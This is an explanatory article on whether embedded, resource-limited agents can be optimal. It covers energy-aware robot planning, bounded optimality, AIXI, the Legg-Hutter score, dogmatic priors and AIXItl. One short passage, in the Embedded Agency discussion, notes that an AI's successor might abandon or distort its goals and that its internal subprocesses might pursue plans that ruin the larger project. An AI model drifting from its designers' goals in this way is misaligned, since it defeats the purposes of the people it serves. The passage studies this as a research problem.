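# Can an embedded agent be optimal relative to its resources?

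## What it means to be optimal, embedded and limited

In the theory of rational choice and in artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal, a company, a chess program or a robot. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several standards of ideal agency, and the best-known describe an agent that is separate from the world it acts on and uses no resources to think. Real agents are embedded, which means they are parts of their environment. They run on its time, memory and energy, and other parts of it can alter or destroy them. Whether such an agent can be optimal relative to its resources depends a good deal on whether "optimal" applies to an action, a stretch of deliberation, or the program that produces both.

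A small robot with one battery is enough to show why this matters. In 2020 Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, in *Balancing Actuation and Computing Energy in Motion Planning*, studied vehicles whose computers use about as much energy as their motors. One of their examples is a toy car that needs 0.91 joules to drive a metre. If the car carries a graphics processor that draws 7.5 watts, one more second of planning costs as much energy as driving another 8.25 metres. The planner works by picking random points on a map, linking neighbouring points that have no obstacle between them, and searching the links for the shortest route. With n points, the energy for the whole trip is

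E(n) = m · L(n) + P · t(n)

where L(n) is the length of the best route found, m the energy needed to drive one metre, P the power of the processor and t(n) the computing time. More points shorten the route and lengthen the computation, so the best n lies somewhere in between.

The robot cannot look up that n, because nobody knows how much shorter the route will get until the processor has used the energy to find it. *Balancing Actuation Energy and Computing Energy in Motion Planning* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2021) describes a program that estimates, after each batch of points, whether another batch would save more energy in driving than it would use in computing. Making the estimate also uses energy, but in simulations on the floor plans of ten MIT buildings, the robot still used less energy in total than with a planner that always processed 20,000 points. On one small processor, the program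 cut total energy by a factor of between 2.1 and 8.9, depending on the building. In a talk on the work, Sudhakar and colleagues showed a run in which the program stopped too early and missed a better route around the obstacles.

Newer robots face the same trade-off on a larger scale, because many run neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. According to *EagleVLA* (2026), powering such a network with a high-end graphics card can cut a robot's battery life sixfold compared with a low-power processor. But the low-power processor is slower, and according to *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), when the network misses its deadline, the robot acts on stale observations and succeeds less often.

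### Actions, policies and programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines an agent's behaviour separately from the machinery that produces it. An environment has a state at each moment. The agent receives a percept, which is what its sensors deliver about that state, and returns an action. The state and the action together determine the next state. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history of states. It belongs to whoever designs or judges the agent, and the agent need not represent it. An environment together with a utility function is called a task environment.

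The designer often does not know which environment the agent will meet. The score is then expected utility, which is the sum of the utility in each possible case multiplied by the probability of that case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses the example of a bet that is equally likely to lose €10 or win €20. If utility equals money, the bet is worth €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing.

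A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and percepts, however much computation the rule takes. A program is the code that produces behaviour, and an architecture is the machine that runs the code with finite speed and memory. Every program on a given machine produces some policy, even if the program is slow, because its action while it is still computing may be to do nothing, but some policies can't be produced by any program on that machine. Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for a machine only if some program on that machine delivers each action at the moment the policy requires it. This is much stricter than being computable, which requires only that the right answer arrive eventually.

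Their chess example shows how much the best action and the best program can differ. An ordinary personal computer plays grandmasters under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would find the best move, but it would lose on time. The computer's best program often picks a slightly worse move and makes it in time. Likewise, the toy car's best program may send it along a longer route even when the best action is to set off along the shortest one.

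### Embedded and dualistic agents

Embedding an agent in its environment raises difficulties beyond limited computation. Russell and Subramanian's definitions describe an agent that is limited but not fully embedded, because it affects the next state of the environment only through its action. Its program can be slow, but running the program does not drain the battery that turns the wheels, and nothing in the environment can rewrite its code. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon had already noticed that the boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convenience. Some of what a theory treats as environment may lie inside the organism's skin, since an organism has to take its top speed and computing capacity as given, much as it takes the terrain as given.

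Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold in his head the whole game and every other game it might turn out to be. He is a dualistic agent, one that interacts with its environment only through actions and percepts. AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation, is the mathematical version of Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant had no comparable theory of Emmy, and they list four obstacles to developing one.

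Alexei can treat his game as a function from button presses to pixels and choose the input with the best result. Emmy has no fixed input and output channels, and her choice is itself one of the facts about her world. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take action A, the probability that she takes B is zero, and the usual formula for how well things would go if she took B divides zero by zero. The world may also contain copies of her, or accurate predictions of what she will do, which makes it unclear how much her decision controls.

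Emmy is also smaller than her world. A standard Bayesian learner starts with a set of possible worlds and discards those that its observations contradict. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate description of a world that includes her, so the true world is not among her hypotheses. Learning theorists call such a problem non-realizable, and several mathematical guarantees about learning assume realizability.

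An embedded agent can reason about itself and change itself, which gives it the chance to improve but also to do damage. If it builds a more capable successor, it has to judge reasoning stronger than its own, and it needs some assurance that the successor will not abandon or distort the original agent's goals.

Finally, Emmy is made of parts, which are the same sort of thing as the rest of the world. These parts can work against each other. If she sets up a process whose only aim is to make money for a larger project, that process may propose plans that make money but ruin the project.

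Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four problems as separate. An agent can modify itself because it consists of parts, and a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, so its input and output channels are no longer clearly defined. The robot with a shared battery has a mild version of this channel problem, because its computing affects its future by draining the battery as well as by moving its wheels.

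### Computability and description length

Some standards of ideal agency rest on ideas from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of instructions and a tape that never runs out. A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps, however large. Some well-defined functions are not computable. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program.

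The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine print the string. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop will print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all strings.

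AIXI measures simplicity by program length. It assigns a weight of 2^−ℓ to a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. The length depends on which universal machine the theorist picked. Switching machines changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, with the same bound for every string. This matters little for very long strings, but it can matter a lot for short ones because a perverse choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large.

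### From satisficing to bounded optimality

Simon wanted to replace "economic man", who calculates everything, with a model of choice that a real organism could follow. He proposed satisficing, which means searching through the options and taking the first one that reaches a preset aspiration level. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it, without needing a probability distribution over future buyers. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon explained that the aspiration level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. The economist George Stigler had treated search as ordinary optimisation, in which the searcher continues until the cost of another look equals its expected benefit. Simon objected that this requires the searcher to estimate those costs and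 benefits in a situation that is already too complicated to calculate.

The statistician I. J. Good called the ordinary principle of maximising expected utility type I rationality. His type II rationality, in the definition that Russell and Subramanian quote, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1967 another statistician, L. J. Savage, gave an example, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of why something like this seems necessary. According to standard theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought to work out the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory which allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, though he could not prove it.

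Russell and Subramanian place these ideas in a sequence of four notions of rationality:

- A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived so far.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that was the right one when it started to deliberate.
- A metalevel rational agent finds, for each decision, the best combination of a computation and the action that the computation selects.
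- A bounded optimal agent behaves as well as possible given its computational resources, because it runs the best program available to its machine.

Perfect rationality requires thought that takes no time. Calculative rationality permits a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long. Metalevel rationality requires an agent to choose its computations optimally. This is Russell and Subramanian's reading of Good's type II rationality, and they allow that there may be others. But choosing the best computation is itself a computation, and often harder than the original problem. The route planner had a small version of this problem when it spent energy deciding whether to spend energy. Bounded optimality avoids the regress by applying the optimisation to the choice of program. The designer, rather than the program, then has to establish that the program is the best one,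 and may be unable to do so.

### Four tests for a standard

In *Bounded Rationality*, Doyle (1998) thought it unlikely that a single right theory of rationality under limits would be found, partly because there are so many ways to weaken the ideal. Four questions help in choosing among the candidate theories.

Some physical program can be boundedly optimal almost by definition, but none can be perfectly rational except in trivial environments. Russell (2017) argues in *Defining Intelligence* that a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group of equals, does better than the rest. This doesn't mean that anybody can find the best program.

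An ideal that no agent meets can still be useful if it lets us tell which of two agents comes closer. Calculative rationality doesn't let us do this, since the chess program that never finishes in time meets the standard, while a quick one that plays well but imperfectly fails it. Satisficing with a fixed aspiration level only separates satisfactory results from unsatisfactory ones. If the threshold is $15,000, sales at $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory.

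A ranking of agents may depend on arbitrary modelling choices. The theorist picks the aspiration level, the universal machine, the probability distribution over environments and the line between agent and world. If another reasonable choice reverses the order of two agents, the ranking reflects the theorist's choices more than the agents' merits. Where to draw the line around the agent also matters in practice. *From Inference Efficiency to Embodied Efficiency* (2026) compares two trimmed versions of a model that controls a robot, one with 20% of its weights removed and the other with 5% removed. The more heavily trimmed version is more efficient when judged by network size, but less efficient once the energy for the robot's movements is included.

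A standard of rationality can be tested by whether it predicts behaviour, but a correct prediction supports the standard only if agents that fall short of it would have behaved differently. Simon granted that perfect rationality, combined with a description of the environment, fully determines what an agent will do, so an economist can make predictions without empirical research. He doubted that the successful predictions were evidence for the assumption. People generally buy less of a good when its price rises, and economists had cited this in support of utility maximisation. But a higher price also shrinks the set of things a buyer can afford, and Simon quoted the economist Gary Becker's finding that many other decision rules, some plainly irrational, lead to the same fall in demand.

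## AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of general intelligence. It builds on a method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s to predict any computable sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it. AIXI uses this method to assign probabilities, then chooses actions using sequential decision theory, which describes how to act when the probabilities are known. The definition sets no limit on how much computation the agent can use. Hutter (2003) argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

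AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. It lives for m cycles and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^−ℓ(q)

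The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, the reference machine, and q is a program for it. Each program is a complete hypothesis about the environment, because it computes the percepts that would follow from any series of actions. The last sum runs over the programs that reproduce every percept so far, together with one possible future. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^−ℓ(q), and these weights make up the universal prior. AIXI learns only by dropping a program from the sum when the program outputs a percept that differs from the one AIXI received. Random environments need no special treatment, because they are equivalent to mixtures of deterministic ones.

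The square bracket contains the reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The Σ and max operators to its left represent the plan. Each Σ averages over the possible next percepts, and each max picks the best action after that percept arrives. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again. AIXI works through the whole tree of possibilities to the end of its life, takes the first action, and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

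Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI can pull one of two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, while the right lever gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer. With one cycle left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right lever's expected reward is only 0.2. With ten cycles left, pulling the left lever every time would give a total reward of 5. But a single pull of the right lever would reveal which program is true, and the expected total is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI tries the right lever first. How much AIXI experiments depends on its prior, and if the longer program had been 20 bits long, AIXI would never have tried the right lever in those ten cycles.

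No computer can evaluate the formula exactly. Hutter calls AIXI limit-computable, meaning that a program could print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that finding the exact best action may be even harder than finding one within a small margin of the best.

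### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By definition, AIXI's policy maximizes expected reward under the universal prior, but this doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in its actual environment.

When the task is only to predict, Solomonoff's method has a bounded expected total error. If a computable probability distribution generates a sequence of bits, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have an expected sum of at most about 0.35 times the distribution's complexity in bits. For a distribution with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the expected sum is at most about 350, even over an infinite sequence.

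Hutter uses two examples to explain why nothing similar can hold for an agent that acts. In the first, the agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and it can't tell beforehand which action leads to which reward. Whatever the agent chooses, there is an environment in which that choice gives it no reward in any later cycle. In the second example, exactly one action is correct. If there are a million possible actions, about 20 bits are enough to describe the environment, but an agent may make 999,999 mistakes before it finds the correct action.

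Hutter therefore proved a weaker property, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also suggested that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction, much as statisticians accept the best Bayesian strategy for a row of slot machines as optimal given its starting assumptions.

### The Legg-Hutter score

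Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the expectation that AIXI maximises into a measure for all agents. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent's policy, μ runs over all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. AIXI has the highest possible score.

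Unlike calculative rationality, the score can also rank agents that fall far short of AIXI. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses the simplest regularities. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, since it excels in one rather complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher than both. Its score rises if the table covers the last two cycles, and rises again if the learner also looks two steps ahead. Looking ahead helps on a playground slide, for example, where climbing brings no reward at first but the ride down brings more than resting at the bottom. *Universal Intelligence* leaves open where a human would rank, since human brains are specialised for the information that human senses deliver.

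The score is not computable because Kolmogorov complexity is not, though one could estimate it by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments. A bigger difficulty for ranking embedded agents is that the score depends only on the policy, not on the time or memory needed to run it. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a table of AIXI's actions for the first k cycles would score almost as high as AIXI if rewards after cycle k count for little. The table is finite, so computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. But it grows exponentially with k, and nobody knows how to fill it in.

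The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, as a justification for the formula. Someone who accepts Occam's razor must still choose a reference machine to measure simplicity. *Universal Intelligence* concedes that changing this machine can change how agents rank, though Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

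### What a bad reference machine does

Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the effect can be as large as possible. Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, which works for any computable policy. In a simple example with two levers, the left lever always gives a reward of 0.02, the right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the policy is to pull left forever.

Suppose we add one environment to an ordinary universal prior, and this environment punishes any departure from the policy of always pulling left. As long as the agent pulls left, the punishing environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary prior. If the agent ever pulls right, it goes to what Leike and Hutter call hell, where the reward is 0 forever. Suppose we also give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply all the ordinary weights by 0.005. The new prior is still universal, because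 every computable environment keeps some positive weight. But the punishing environment now has about 99% of the total weight, and all the other environments together have about 1%.

AIXI with this prior pulls the left lever and receives 0.02. The punishing environment and the ordinary prior had predicted this percept equally well, so their relative weights stay the same, even after a million pulls. If AIXI considers pulling the right lever instead, it assigns a 99% probability to receiving 0. Even if every ordinary environment gave the maximum reward of 1 for ever, its expected average reward would be below 0.01. Once AIXI has learned what the left lever gives, it expects 0.02 from staying with it, so it never pulls the right lever. In the general theorem, AIXI sticks to the chosen policy for as long as it expects more than a threshold ε from doing so, and the theorist can make ε as small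 as desired.

This prior comes from a reference machine that is close to the ordinary one by the usual measure. With ε at 0.01, ordinary programs are only seven bits longer on it. Those seven bits would add a small, fixed number of errors for a predictor, because it sees the next item in the sequence regardless of what it predicted, which reveals any mistake. AIXI, however, gets evidence only about the actions it takes. It learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but a bias against an untried action can last forever.

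AIXI can predict badly when it values rewards far into the future. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it guesses correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then do worse than coin-tossing. If it maximizes only the next reward, the problem disappears, because the threat of losing later rewards can't deter it from leaving that policy.

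These constructions make the ranking of agents depend on the choice of reference machine. For any reference machine, there is another whose AIXI scores nearly the minimum on the first. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores nearly the maximum on some machine. The theory also doesn't predict behaviour unless someone specifies the machine. For an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is AIXI's policy under some universal prior, so no behaviour could be evidence that the agent is not AIXI.

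Leike and Hutter accept that theorists should treat such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that rules them out. Markus Müller tried to find one by studying how easily universal machines can simulate one another and looking for a probability distribution over machines that this process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Requiring the machine to be simple doesn't obviously help, because the extra information in a dogmatic machine is mostly a description of the policy it makes the agent follow, and a policy like "always pull left" has a short description. Any such requirement also has to measure simplicity relative to some machine. The result doesn't depend on placing a copy of the whole prior inside one environment, either. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reaches the same conclusion by giving each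 environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent leaves the policy.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the reference machine, but every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments, so the criterion can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. If two policies differ, there is a history after which they first take different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the second's. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it isn't at least as good as the first everywhere. This holds for any two policies that differ, so no policy is Pareto dominated.

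The remaining standard concerns the long run. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore added bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent and proved that its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. AIXI does not have this property. But an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap, where there may be no more value to lose and the best policy is easy to find. Lattimore's agent also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, which makes it a poor choice for controlling a robot that can drive off a ledge.

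### AIXItl

Hutter answered the complaint that AIXI is uncomputable with a version called AIXItl. This algorithm competes with all programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle, and it does so by running them.

Every candidate program has to output two things in each cycle, an action and a number. The number is a claim about how much reward the program can expect, as measured by the universal prior. To prevent boasting, Hutter admits only programs that provably never claim more than their true expectation. The algorithm goes as follows:

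1. Before its first action, AIXItl generates every string of a fixed length and checks whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof and discards those longer than l bits.
2. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for t steps. A program that has not finished by then gets a claim of zero.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept, and returns to step 2.

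AIXItl's actions thus come with claims at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Hutter also considered the more direct method of restricting the universal prior to short, fast programs and planning by brute force. He rejected it because the resulting agent would be sure to beat only other brute-force planners, which are very poor at chess.

There are up to 2^l programs of the permitted length, so each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. Suppose l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and each program needs a millionth of a second. One action would then take about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The initial search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

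AIXItl therefore needs only finite computation, but it is not efficient. The limits t and l apply to the programs it runs, and AIXItl itself uses vastly more time than any of them. On a machine fast enough for AIXItl, another program could also use t · 2^l steps per cycle, and Hutter's theorem does not compare AIXItl with such programs. Bounded optimality requires that comparison, since it compares a program with all others that the same machine can run.

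AIXItl's reliance on proofs can also make it overlook good programs. A chess program that wins by good rules of thumb may have no short proof of how much reward it will collect. The reward it can provably claim might then be close to zero, and AIXItl would pass over its excellent moves. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well long before they can justify what they do, though he doubts that good decisions and their justification are ever completely separate at higher levels of complexity.

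Hutter's theory separates learning from few observations from computing quickly, and he regards this as one of its central insights. His example is a message encrypted with a public key. Very little information is missing, because the public key already determines how to decode the message, so AIXI can learn to read it almost at once. A real computer would have to factor an enormous number first. The separation makes the mathematics elegant, but it leaves out the trade-off that the toy car's planner had to manage. AIXItl never decides whether more computing is worthwhile, because it runs every program on its list in every cycle.

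### A world that contains AIXI

AIXI's reasoning takes place outside its environment, although Hutter often loosely describes the agent as "embedded" in an unknown environment. In his 2003 definition, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The environment therefore cannot read or alter AIXI's reasoning, which uses none of the environment's resources.

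If AIXI were part of its environment, its hypotheses would not include the true environment. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program that described a world containing AIXI would have to reproduce AIXI's reasoning, which no program can do. The learning problem is then non-realizable, and the guarantees that AIXI will learn to predict well no longer apply. AIXItl is computable but has a similar problem, because the programs it runs get only t steps each and cannot simulate AIXItl itself, which takes t · 2^l steps.

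A defender of AIXI could reply that it only has to predict which percepts follow from its actions, not itself, and that this part of the world may well be computable. This is a fair answer as long as the agent influences the world only through its actions.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize with a simple action, or it can crack the box and take all ten. To crack the box, it must reverse a hash, a scrambling function that is easy to compute but takes a great deal of computation to undo. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent's computing gives off too much heat, the box destroys itself and all the prizes. Soares argues that AIXI is not equipped for this game because its model of the world doesn't represent the hardware it runs on, so it can't consider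 that thinking longer might produce more heat.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, doesn't think the example is very good. AIXI will never run on hardware, so the question must be about an approximation of it. If the approximation controls which computations its hardware performs, those choices are among its actions, and it will learn that some of them lead to heat and ruined prizes. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, since it punishes the agent for something it can't change. Even then, an agent with experience of similar situations will predict that it is about to heat up. Whether the approximation has this control depends largely on where one draws the boundary around it.

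Wyeth's objection is convincing about learning, but the game is still a problem for the Legg-Hutter score. Two programs can have the same policy, both outputting the code that opens the box, while one retrieves the code from memory, stays cool and wins ten prizes, and the other computes it, overheats and wins none. Both get the same score because it is a function of the policy. To account for the heat, a theorist would have to evaluate programs running on particular machines.

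Wyeth offers two variants that he considers better. In one, overheating damages the agent's own hardware, so that it takes actions it didn't choose. In the other, which Samuel Alexander suggested, a robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. The radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. A sensible robot would learn to avoid those rooms, but one that reasoned like AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

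This follows from AIXI's equation, which takes a max over the agent's actions at every future cycle. AIXI therefore evaluates a visit to the room assuming it will choose the best action at every step inside. The equation has no term for the probability that AIXI will take a different action. AIXI can't learn that probability from a record of its past misbehaviour, because its hypotheses take actions as given and predict only percepts.

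Wyeth and Hutter devised a patched version called hardened AIXI. At every step, it recomputes which actions it chose in the past. If the robot's arm did something else, hardened AIXI can treat the difference as a fact about the environment and learn when to expect it.

### Joint AIXI

A more thorough remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's method to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both, rather than taking the actions as given. To choose an action, it works out which percepts would probably follow in a sequence that continues with each possible action. The universal distribution gives every finite sequence some positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero, even for an action it is almost sure it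 won't take.

Ordinary AIXI adjusts a hypothesis's weight only according to how well it predicts percepts, whereas joint AIXI also counts the agent's actions as evidence. If one hypothesis gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, the weight of the first relative to the second grows ninefold before the next percept arrives. This makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential decision theorist, an agent that judges an action partly by what taking it would indicate about the world. But AIXI's choices are not computable, even when the agent has to predict them. So the sequence that joint AIXI has to learn may come from a process outside its hypotheses, and poor predictions of actions can distort the weights it needs for predicting percepts.

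Wyeth and Hutter tested this in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Because a short program describes this rule, ordinary AIXI gives a fixed positive probability to an endless run of copied digits, whatever the actions are. For joint AIXI, they proved that the probability of the whole run of copies falls towards zero for some sequence of actions (Theorem 7). However long that run becomes, the agent continues to have doubts about whether the next digit will be a copy. The guarantees for ordinary AIXI require the environment model to give every sequence of percepts at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the ordinary model gives it. It follows that joint AIXI's model lacks this property (Theorem 8).

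Part of the problem is that Solomonoff's distribution includes programs that print a few symbols and then nothing more. The probabilities of the possible next symbols therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder goes to the possibility that the sequence has ended. The usual correction, called normalisation, divides each probability by their sum. With this correction, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct next percept tends to 1 whatever actions the agent takes (Theorem 11). The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. Wyeth and Hutter have not settled whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, but they think it unlikely.

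The failure in the copying environment also doesn't prove that joint AIXI would fail when choosing its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter could prove little about which actions it would choose, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. The sequence that defeats the learner has to be uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce it. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, which led them to look for variants such as reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent.

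## Bounded optimality, the best program for a given machine

Hardened AIXI and joint AIXI change what the agent can model, but both still have unlimited computation. Bounded optimality limits the computation instead, but keeps the agent outside its world. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run, given the machine's finite speed and memory. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz was using the term in 1987, and Russell and Subramanian later defined it precisely and proved that some very simple agents meet the definition.

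### Two definitions

Russell and Subramanian call a policy an agent function. Let V(f, E) be the expected utility of following policy f in a set of environments E. Their Definition 5 describes the perfectly rational agent as the one with the policy

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E)

The maximum runs over every possible policy, and the formula doesn't mention a machine at all.

They model the machine as an architecture M, an interpreter that runs a program in short steps. At each step, M takes the program l, the program's internal state and the current percept, carries out a limited number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. The internal state carries unfinished calculations over to the next step, so an action may be a response to a percept from many steps earlier.

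Running l on M in this way produces one particular policy, Agent(l, M). If L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, the feasible policies are

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Definition 6 then says that a bounded optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax_{l in L_M} V(l, M, E)

where V(l, M, E) is the score of the policy Agent(l, M). The environments and the utility function are the same as in Definition 5. Only the set of candidates has changed, from all policies to the ones the machine can deliver on time.

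In the chess example, the computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits. Russell and Subramanian calculate that it can therefore hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs don't play legal chess, but each would earn some expected number of points against a given population of grandmasters. At least one has the highest expectation, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

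### How long to think about how long to think

Suppose a chess program has three minutes for a move. It can examine positions in many orders, and some order will lead it to the best move in time. Type II rationality, as Russell and Subramanian read it, requires the program to follow the best of these orders. But to recognise the best order, the program would already have to know a great deal about which move is best. A second program could pick the order, but its work would also use up some of the three minutes, and it would take a third program to settle whether the second picked well, and so on. As long as we look at one decision at a time, there is no good place to stop, because any shortcut means accepting a worse computation when a better one was available.

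Bounded optimality avoids this problem by judging the shortcut over all the decisions the agent will face. For example, one program might spend a fortieth of its remaining time on every move, while another first spends a second estimating how difficult the position is and then decides how long to think. Only the second program reasons about its own reasoning, but bounded optimality doesn't rank it higher or lower for that. Both programs have the same time limit, which includes the extra second, and the better one is the one that earns more points. Nobody has to justify the level at which the reasoning stops, because that level is part of the program and the program is scored as a whole. A crude rule that wastes time on easy positions can belong to the best program if a cleverer rule would take more time than it saved.

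*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts the selection of computations as part of an agent's total work, along with reading observations and updating beliefs.

The answer depends on the agent making many decisions. Russell and Subramanian note that type II rationality and bounded optimality coincide if a designer builds an agent for one decision in one situation. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students. He concluded that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

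By 2017 Russell was putting the point more strongly. He said that rational action does not make sense as a notion for a bounded system, since an agent can't be expected to calculate what to do when the calculation is impossible. In his view, we can only discuss which configuration would do best on average. This claim is stronger than the definitions require. A chess move can still be a blunder by the standard of Definition 5, but it no longer follows that the program that made it was bad.

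### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian had to restrict the machine severely to prove that a particular program is bounded optimal. Their machine can only run ready-made decision rules one after another, so a program is a list of rules in a fixed order. Each rule takes a fixed time and recommends an action with a known expected reward, which they call the rule's quality. When the deadline arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished. After each action the environment resets to a new random situation, so a program that is best for one episode is best for the agent's whole life.

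Their example has three rules. Rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

If the agent knows the deadline, the best program is the single best rule that finishes in time. With six seconds available, that is rule 2. A single rule is also best if there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting. With a penalty of 0.05 a second, rule 3 is best, with a net score of 0.35.

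Now suppose the deadline is uncertain. It is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives. If the machine runs rule 1 and then rule 2, the first finishes at 2 seconds and the second at 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5 and later with probability 0.3, so the program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding rule 3 at the end makes no difference, because it would finish at 14 seconds. Running rule 3 alone scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

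On a machine twice as fast, every run time halves and the order of these two programs reverses. The same formula gives the other scores in this table:

| Program | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule 3 alone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Rule 2, then rule 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

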